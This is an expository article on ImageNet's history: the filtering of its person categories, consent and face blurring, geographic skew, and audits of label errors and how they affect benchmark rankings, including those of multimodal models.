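Twelve graduate students from four countries began the filtering by marking each synset as offensive, sensitive or safe. Offensive synsets are insulting in any context, such as profanities and racial slurs. Sensitive ones, such as "orphan", "separatist" and "Zen Buddhist", can hurt when applied to a person inappropriately. The students had to read the definitions, because "lightweight" can mean a class of wrestler, which is safe, or a person of no importance, which is not. Their instructions were to mark a synset as unsafe if they could think of any reason to leave it out. They marked 1,593 synsets, or 56 per cent, as offensive or sensitive.

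Outright insults were probably fewer than sensitive terms. In their September 2019 summary, Yang, Qinami and colleagues mention 2,394 synsets that were either safe or sensitive. If that count comes from the same round of marking, 438 synsets were offensive and 1,155 were sensitive.

Mechanical Turk workers then rated the 1,239 safe synsets for imageability, which psychologists define as how easily a word calls up a mental picture. The scale ran from 1, very hard, to 5, very easy. To catch careless workers, the team added 20 test synsets, ten of which plainly deserved a 5 ("skier") and ten a 1 ("agnostic"). If a worker gives rating rᵢ to test synset i, the correct rating is xᵢ, and the worker answers n of these tests, then

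error = √[(1/n) × Σᵢ (rᵢ − xᵢ)²]

The team discarded all ratings from anyone whose error was 2 or more. A worker who clicked 3 every time would always be two points off, just enough to be excluded.

The team kept collecting ratings for a synset until the last three were all within one standard deviation of the average of the earlier ones. Suppose the ratings are 4, 5, 4, 4 and 5. The first two average 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The next three all lie between 4 and 5, so the team stops with a score of 4.4. Synsets took 8.8 ratings on average, and more when people disagreed.

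The median score was 2.60, with "rock star" at 4.86 and "hobbyist" at 1.20. After looking through the results, the team chose 4 as the lowest acceptable score, and 158 synsets reached it.

| Result | Synsets | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, imageability below 4 | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe, imageability 4 or more | 158 | 133,697 |
| Whole person subtree | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

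The team had doubts about the ratings. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0 and "sister" 4.6, although nothing in a photograph of a woman shows that she is either. The workers may have pictured their own relatives. Unfamiliar words scored low, so "cotter", a word for a Scottish peasant, got 1.70, while "peasant" itself got 3.36. High scores didn't prevent stereotypes either. The pictures for "mother" mostly showed women holding children, although a woman can be a mother without a child in the picture.

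The team also tested whether a neural network recognised the imageable categories more accurately. They trained a network on 700 pictures from each of 143 safe synsets and tested it on 200 more. Accuracy was 63.8 per cent on the imageable synsets and 53.0 per cent on the others. The correlation between a synset's imageability and the network's accuracy was weak (r = 0.23), with imageability accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

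The exceptions explain why the link between imageability and the network's accuracy is so weak. "Bridegroom" scored 5.0 for imageability, but the network classified only 40 per cent of its pictures correctly, mainly because WordNet has two almost identical synsets for bridegrooms. "Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, scored 2.5, but the network classified 89 per cent correctly. Many of the pictures showed ancient objects, which are easy to tell from photographs of people. High accuracy therefore does not prove that a label makes sense, because a network can classify a category well even when its pictures are wrong.

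### Who was in the pictures

The team next studied the people in the remaining categories, using 100 random photographs from each of the 139 synsets that had enough. Mechanical Turk workers recorded the apparent gender, skin colour and age group of the people who fitted the label, and at least two workers had to agree on each answer.

Women, people over 40 and people with dark skin were underrepresented in most categories. On average, only 6.2 per cent of a category's pictures showed someone with dark skin. The share was much higher in some categories, including "rapper" (66.4 per cent) and "basketball player" (34.5 per cent), which fitted stereotypes. It was 51.9 per cent for "first lady" because most of that category's pictures showed Michelle Obama.

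Collecting more pictures would probably have repeated the search engines' bias, so the team designed a web tool that balanced a category by leaving pictures out. For example, about 90 per cent of the people pictured under "programmer" might be men, while about 20 per cent of American programmers are women. A user could ask for an 80–20 split to match the workforce or an even split to train a classifier. The team left that choice to users because the right mix depends on the purpose and the country.

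The tool could also have revealed how workers had labelled particular people. If a photograph disappears when a user balances a mostly male category, the workers presumably thought it showed a man. To guard against this, users would have to request at least two groups, each with at least ten pictures, and the tool would always leave out 10 per cent of the smallest group as well. An even split of 180 men and 20 women would therefore keep 18 of each, or 36 of the 200 pictures. Balancing gender and skin colour together would leave even fewer, so the tool handled only one attribute at a time. The team estimated that it could balance 131 synsets by gender, 117 by skin colour and 81 by age.

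The team withheld the workers' answers for each photograph because a wrong guess about somebody's gender, skin colour or age could distress that person. With those answers, researchers could have measured how often a classifier fails for each group.

### What left the download, and what didn't

The filtered database came out in March 2021. ImageNet (2021) put the number of synsets removed at 2,702, but the correct figure is almost certainly 2,674. That is the difference between the 21,841 categories in the old release and the 19,167 in the new one, and it matches the number that failed the two filters. The number of images fell by 1,043,587, which is the total for those synsets, according to figures in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024). The release went further than the plan in the paper, which was to remove only the unsafe synsets and mark the ones with low imageability.

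Some pictures from the removed categories stayed in ImageNet because they were also in another category. Luccioni and Crawford found 25,593 of them, including pictures from "cover girl" that remained under "G-string".

The team apparently never released the balancing tool. Sharlach reported in February 2020 that it was coming, but the team didn't mention it in the 2021 announcement. In August 2026 the project page for *Towards Fairer Datasets* still had only the paper, its citation and the blog post.

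Unfiltered copies are easy to find. In May 2026, the file-sharing site Academic Torrents still listed the whole 1.31-terabyte database as *Imagenet Full (Fall 2011 release)*. Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, hosts both filtered and unfiltered copies. In March 2026, its *All the ImageNets* page showed about 4,930 downloads for an unfiltered copy and fewer than 700 for three filtered ones combined.

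Researchers have also kept training on the old categories. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 models pre-trained on full ImageNet or versions of it. Of the 20 trained since the filtered release came out, only one used it.

### Classifying people at all

Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removal as a first step but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would settle the deeper issues (The Art Newspaper, 2019). Crawford still held this view in 2024, when she and Luccioni pointed out that the 158 remaining categories include "friend" and "stranger", which depend on a relationship that a photograph can't show. The "sleeper" category includes photographs of people asleep on trains and in bed, unaware of the camera. Luccioni and Crawford object to any system that assigns people an identity based on their appearance, a practice they call "automated essentialism".

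Yang, Qinami and colleagues concede part of this. They called a synset safe if its name wasn't offensive, but they warn that inferring even a safe synset from a picture may be impossible or unethical. They think some uses are justified, such as a safety system that looks for swimmers. This is a good answer for categories like "swimmer" and "skier", which describe something visible in a photograph.

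The critics have a stronger case about categories that describe relationships, beliefs and character. The filter removed most of these, but it kept "daughter" because it was based on how easily a word brings a picture to mind. A better test would have been whether a picture can show that the word applies to the person in it. Neither filter dealt with consent, since nobody asked the people in the remaining 133,697 pictures whether they agreed to be included.

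Crawford and Paglen also saw a drawback in taking datasets offline. Researchers had already trained models on them, and without the data nobody can trace the source of a model's biases. The copies still in circulation preserve that evidence, along with the photographs and their labels.

### Faces in the Challenge's pictures

The filtering did not change the Challenge subset, which most researchers use. Its pictures often include people who happen to be with the labeled object or animal, such as someone sitting on a chair or walking a dog.

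In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) argue that the consent of the people in the photographs matters. Medical and psychological researchers have long needed informed consent from the people they study, but computer scientists collected millions of images of faces without asking. A Creative Commons licence doesn't solve this, because it covers copyright and not the consent of the person in the photograph.

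Prabhu and Birhane also searched the Challenge subset, which has more than a million pictures, for pornographic and voyeuristic ones. They found 62 in five categories of clothing such as "bikini" and "miniskirt", including photographs taken up women's skirts or secretly on beaches. The small number doesn't lessen the harm to each woman. Using reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture online, they could identify people in such categories, among them teachers and professors. They kept the details private to avoid drawing attention to the victims.

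They wanted ethics boards to review large datasets, and they suggested removing the offending pictures, blurring faces, or paying people who agreed to be photographed. They admit that only rich institutions might be able to afford payment and that most of the volunteers might be poor. Their audit also covered Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures that the 2009 ImageNet paper called TinyImage. Like ImageNet, it took its labels from WordNet, and its makers withdrew it.

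ImageNet's makers began blurring the faces in its pictures. For *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) ran Amazon's face detector on 1,431,093 pictures and paid Mechanical Turk workers to correct its mistakes. In 50 pictures of gorillas, the detector wrongly marked 32 areas as human faces, and the workers cut that to seven. The final count was 562,626 faces in 243,198 pictures, or 17 per cent of the pictures. Prabhu and Birhane's software had found faces in only 83,436 pictures.

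The team then trained 15 kinds of neural network on the original pictures and again on blurred ones. Blurring lowered top-1 accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points and top-5 accuracy by 0.4. The losses were much larger for objects that people hold or wear close to their faces, with top-5 accuracy falling by 8.9 points for harmonicas and 8.7 for masks. Networks pre-trained on the blurred pictures did about as well as those pre-trained on the originals at recognising scenes and detecting objects. Results were mixed on a task about faces, where AlexNet lost nearly five points and one version of ResNet gained about eight.

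Blurring reduces accuracy only slightly, but it doesn't guarantee privacy. Yang, Yau and colleagues warn that height or clothing can still identify someone. Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues note in *PASS* (2021) that a reverse image search may also lead from the blurred picture to the original. Their Oxford group built a dataset of 1.4 million pictures with no people in them. Networks pre-trained on it did about as well on other tasks as networks pre-trained on ImageNet, even at working out human poses. The dataset has no labels, so it can't replace ImageNet as a test, but pictures of people who never agreed to be included seem largely unnecessary for pre-training.

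In March 2021, VentureBeat reported Prabhu and Birhane's complaint that the first version of the blurring paper didn't cite its critics. Russakovsky promised a citation, and the final version has one. ImageNet's makers told VentureBeat that they planned to replace the unblurred Challenge pictures with the blurred ones. Three years later, according to Luccioni and Crawford, the ImageNet site was offering both versions.

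## What the labels and scores measure, 2014–2026

By 2017 the best program in the Challenge got only 2.3 per cent of the test pictures wrong. An error rate that low is meaningful only if nearly all the labels are correct, and ImageNet's makers believed they were. In 2014 Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test pictures by hand and found five wrong labels, an error rate of about 0.3 per cent. Later audits found rates of up to about 12 per cent, partly because the teams differed in what they counted as wrong and partly because the first check missed some mistakes.

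### A correct label and a sensible answer

ImageNet's Mechanical Turk workers judged one proposed name at a time, without knowing what the other categories were, so a label can be correct even when another category describes the picture better.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a desk labelled "computer mouse". The photograph does show a mouse, but it also shows a keyboard, a space bar, a mobile phone, a window shade, a sweatshirt, a T-shirt and the desk, and the Challenge has a category for each of them. A program whose first guess is "desk" is right about the picture, but the top-1 score counts it as wrong. Allowing five guesses only partly solves this. A program that recognises all eight things and lists five of them at random will leave out the mouse three times in eight and be marked wrong, even though everything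 it listed is in the picture.

### Two people against GoogLeNet

Russakovsky and colleagues also measured how well people did. One person practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, choosing up to five names for each from a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures per category. This person's top-5 error was 5.1 per cent, against 6.8 per cent for GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, on the same pictures. A second person, who had practised on only 100 pictures, got 12.0 per cent of 258 pictures wrong, while GoogLeNet got 5.8 per cent of them wrong.

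ResNet's 3.6 per cent error a year later was lower than either person's, but this doesn't show that machines had begun to see better than people. The 5.1 per cent is one person's score. More than a third of that person's mistakes were over breeds and species, in a test with 120 kinds of dog, and nearly half of the second person's came from not thinking of the right category. Those are failures of specialist knowledge and memory. More of GoogLeNet's mistakes were visual. About a fifth involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, which caused none of the first person's mistakes. Another 13 per cent were on photographs with colour filters.

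The two people also made different mistakes. Both were wrong on only 2.4 per cent of the 204 pictures they both labelled, about half of GoogLeNet's error rate.

### New pictures

Another worry was that researchers had used the same pictures for too long. Because the test labels were hidden, most papers reported scores on the validation set, 50,000 pictures meant for checking progress. If researchers repeatedly choose the design that scores best on those pictures, they may end up with programs that do worse on others.

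Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took pictures uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as ImageNet's, gave Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions and kept 10,000 pictures. Top-1 accuracy was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test set. The best program's top-1 accuracy fell from 83 to 72 per cent. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 96 to 90 per cent, a drop equal to roughly five years of progress.

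The order of the programs hardly changed, however. Their new scores lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

For the 152-layer ResNet, which had scored 78.3 per cent, this predicts 66.7, and the actual figure was 67.0. The slope is the interesting part. If years of tuning had fitted programs to the old pictures, the newest programs should have lost the most. A slope above 1 means that they lost the least. Recht and colleagues concluded that their pictures were slightly harder, and they could bring back almost the old scores by keeping only the easiest candidates. Later work traced the gap to a statistical bias in how they had selected pictures, according to Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*

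### New labels

Beyer and colleagues relabeled the original validation set. Six programs proposed names for each picture, and the team kept the original label where all six agreed with it. For each of the other 24,889 pictures, five people judged up to eight proposed names side by side. The new set, ReaL (short for "reassessed labels"), has 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. The team dropped the remaining 3,163 pictures because no proposed name was accepted.

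ReaL counts a program's answer as correct if its first guess is any of the accepted names for the picture. The team also graded the original ImageNet labels as if they were a program's guesses, and they scored 90.0 per cent. Two programs did slightly better, with just over 90.5 per cent. By 2020, the best programs described the pictures about as well as the labels researchers used to grade them.

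Some of the programs' accuracy came from learning which of several correct names is usually the official label in ImageNet. For example, most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A program that recognised everything and picked one valid name at random would match the official label about 30 per cent of the time, but two of the best programs matched it 71 per cent of the time.

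Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, traced such problems to the question the original workers were asked. In a sample of 10,000 pictures, 2,156 showed objects from more than one category. For 650 of those, most people thought the main object was not the labelled one. A picture labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, may be mostly military uniform. The team first asked workers about one name at a time, as ImageNet's makers had. For nearly 40 per cent of the pictures, workers accepted another name at least as often as the official one. They accepted far fewer names when they had to choose between them.

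Programs were about ten percentage points less accurate on pictures with several objects, but the gap almost disappeared when naming any of the objects counted as correct.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a trained network to flag 5,440 doubtful labels in the validation set. Five Mechanical Turk workers then compared each flagged label with the network's alternative. The team counted 2,916 errors, or 5.8 per cent of the set, but that includes 597 pictures for which both labels were right and 598 on which the workers reached no majority. The clear errors are the 1,428 pictures where most workers preferred the alternative and the 293 where neither label fitted, which together make up 3.4 per cent of the set. The true figure could well be higher, since nobody checked the pictures that the network hadn't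 flagged.

By 2022 the best programs made so few mistakes that researchers could go through them by hand. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan et al., 2022) reviewed 676 apparent mistakes and judged 298 of the answers acceptable. Of the 378 real mistakes, about 40 per cent were major.

### Herons, ferrets and the 99.7 per cent

None of these audits relied on people who knew much about animals, although wild animals make up 27 per cent of the Challenge's categories. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) had 20 specialists check all 13,450 validation pictures of wild animals, and found that 12.3 per cent of the labels were wrong, ranging from 7 per cent for birds to 27 per cent for reptiles. Of the pictures labelled "crane", 22 per cent showed herons or egrets. Nearly all the pictures labelled "black-footed ferret", an endangered nocturnal animal, showed pet ferrets indoors.

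The specialists also found that about 12 per cent of the animal categories overlapped with another category. WordNet's hierarchy separates "meerkat" from "mongoose", although a meerkat is a kind of mongoose. The categories "tusker" and "African elephant" also overlap.

These results are hard to reconcile with the makers' figure of 99.7 per cent accuracy. The wrong animal labels alone number about 1,650, or 3.3 per cent of the whole validation set. The organisers had divided the validation and test pictures at random, so a sample of 1,500 test pictures should contain around 50 mislabelled wild animals. The makers found only five errors of any kind, too few to be explained by chance. They most likely missed the same errors as the original workers, because a heron looks like a crane to most people. Russakovsky and colleagues did say that most of the remaining errors were in such closely related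 categories, and that they couldn't afford experts for so many pictures.

Volkov and colleagues, at the Czech Technical University in Prague, have since relabelled the whole validation set with seven trained annotators. They found that about 12 per cent of the pictures had wrong original labels. Of these pictures, 1,886 showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories, 2,763 showed one thing with the wrong label, and 1,387 showed several things but not the labelled one. A third of all the pictures had more than one valid label, compared with 11 to 22 per cent in earlier studies.

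The difference from those studies is partly due to effort. The annotators first marked every object they could find, including some only a few dozen pixels across, until the team saw that the labels depended on how hard each person looked. After that, they marked only what stood out at first sight. They also weren't wildlife specialists. The team traced one photograph to a biologist in Utah to establish that a "Saharan horned viper" was really a sidewinder, a similar snake.

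### Whether the rankings survive

Wrong labels matter less when ranking programs if they lower every score equally. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting ImageNet's labels left the ranking unchanged. But larger networks had reproduced more of the labelling errors, and the team calculated that a small ResNet would overtake a larger one if the share of mislabelled pictures rose by just 6 per cent.

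The new labels from Prague show a similar tendency. The last column of this table covers single-object pictures that were originally mislabeled.

| Program | Original labels | New labels | Original label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% | 36.3% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 36.7% |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |
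| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% | 45.7% |

On the corrected labels, the first two places stay the same, but SigLIP 2, which learned from pictures and their captions, overtakes EfficientNetV2. The three programs that ranked highest on the original labels were trained on ImageNet's own labels, and they gain least from the corrections. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL are multimodal models, general-purpose language models that also take pictures. They gain five or six points and do best where the original label was wrong. The old scores therefore understated their ability, though they still trail the specialised programs by more than ten points on the corrected labels.

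How researchers put the question matters even more for multimodal language models. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, gave LLaVA-OneVision the list of 1,000 categories and counted any answer outside it as wrong. The model scored 43.4 per cent on the original labels. It scored 62.0 per cent when it could answer freely and the team matched each answer to the category closest in meaning.

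### Where the pictures came from

Relabelling can't add photographs that nobody took or uploaded. Shankar and colleagues concluded in *No Classification without Representation* (2017) that ImageNet and a similar collection, Open Images, may not be geographically varied enough to represent the developing world. A classifier trained on Open Images recognised bridegrooms from the United States and Australia more consistently than those from Ethiopia and Pakistan.

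*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries et al., 2019) tested six recognition systems on photographs of household items from homes around the world. All six were substantially more accurate on photographs from richer homes. Dish soap looks different from one country to another, and a toothbrush is harder to recognise in a home without a bathroom. The study tested finished systems, so it can't show how much of the gap came from ImageNet.

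Luccioni and Rolnick found the same skew in ImageNet's choice of birds. Of the 25 categories that name a single species, 60 per cent occur in the United States and 48 per cent in Europe, which have only 8.4 and 5.0 per cent of the world's bird species. Of about sixty eagle species, only the bald eagle, America's national bird, has its own category. Failing on African birds barely lowers a program's score on a test with this skew, so the problem doesn't show in the results.

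### ImageNet's place today

Top-1 accuracy on the validation set is still the most commonly reported score in visual recognition, according to Volkov and colleagues, and most papers still use the original 2012 labels. About 12 per cent of those labels are wrong, so a lead of a point or two among the highest-scoring programs is weak evidence that one recognises images better than another. The score can still distinguish programs whose accuracy differs widely.

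Researchers have also built harder tests from ImageNet's pictures and categories, and labelling errors have carried over into them. Volkov and colleagues estimate that six such tests have label error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as the original's. Tests made of pictures that programs fail on are especially likely to contain wrong labels, because a wrong label can itself cause a program to fail. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that at least 36 per cent of the labels in one such test, ImageNet-Hard, are wrong.

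Newer vision tests require more than naming an object. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 questions that people find easy, on tasks such as counting, reading text and tracking objects. Multimodal models showed consistent weaknesses on them.

Models make some visual mistakes less often when they use software that lets them work through a problem in many steps. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested four pairings of a model with such software on 387 tasks. The pairings misidentified an object, person or role 147 times, compared with 181 times for the models alone. But they assumed that things overlapping in a picture were lined up in real space 101 times, almost as often as the models alone, which did so 102 times.
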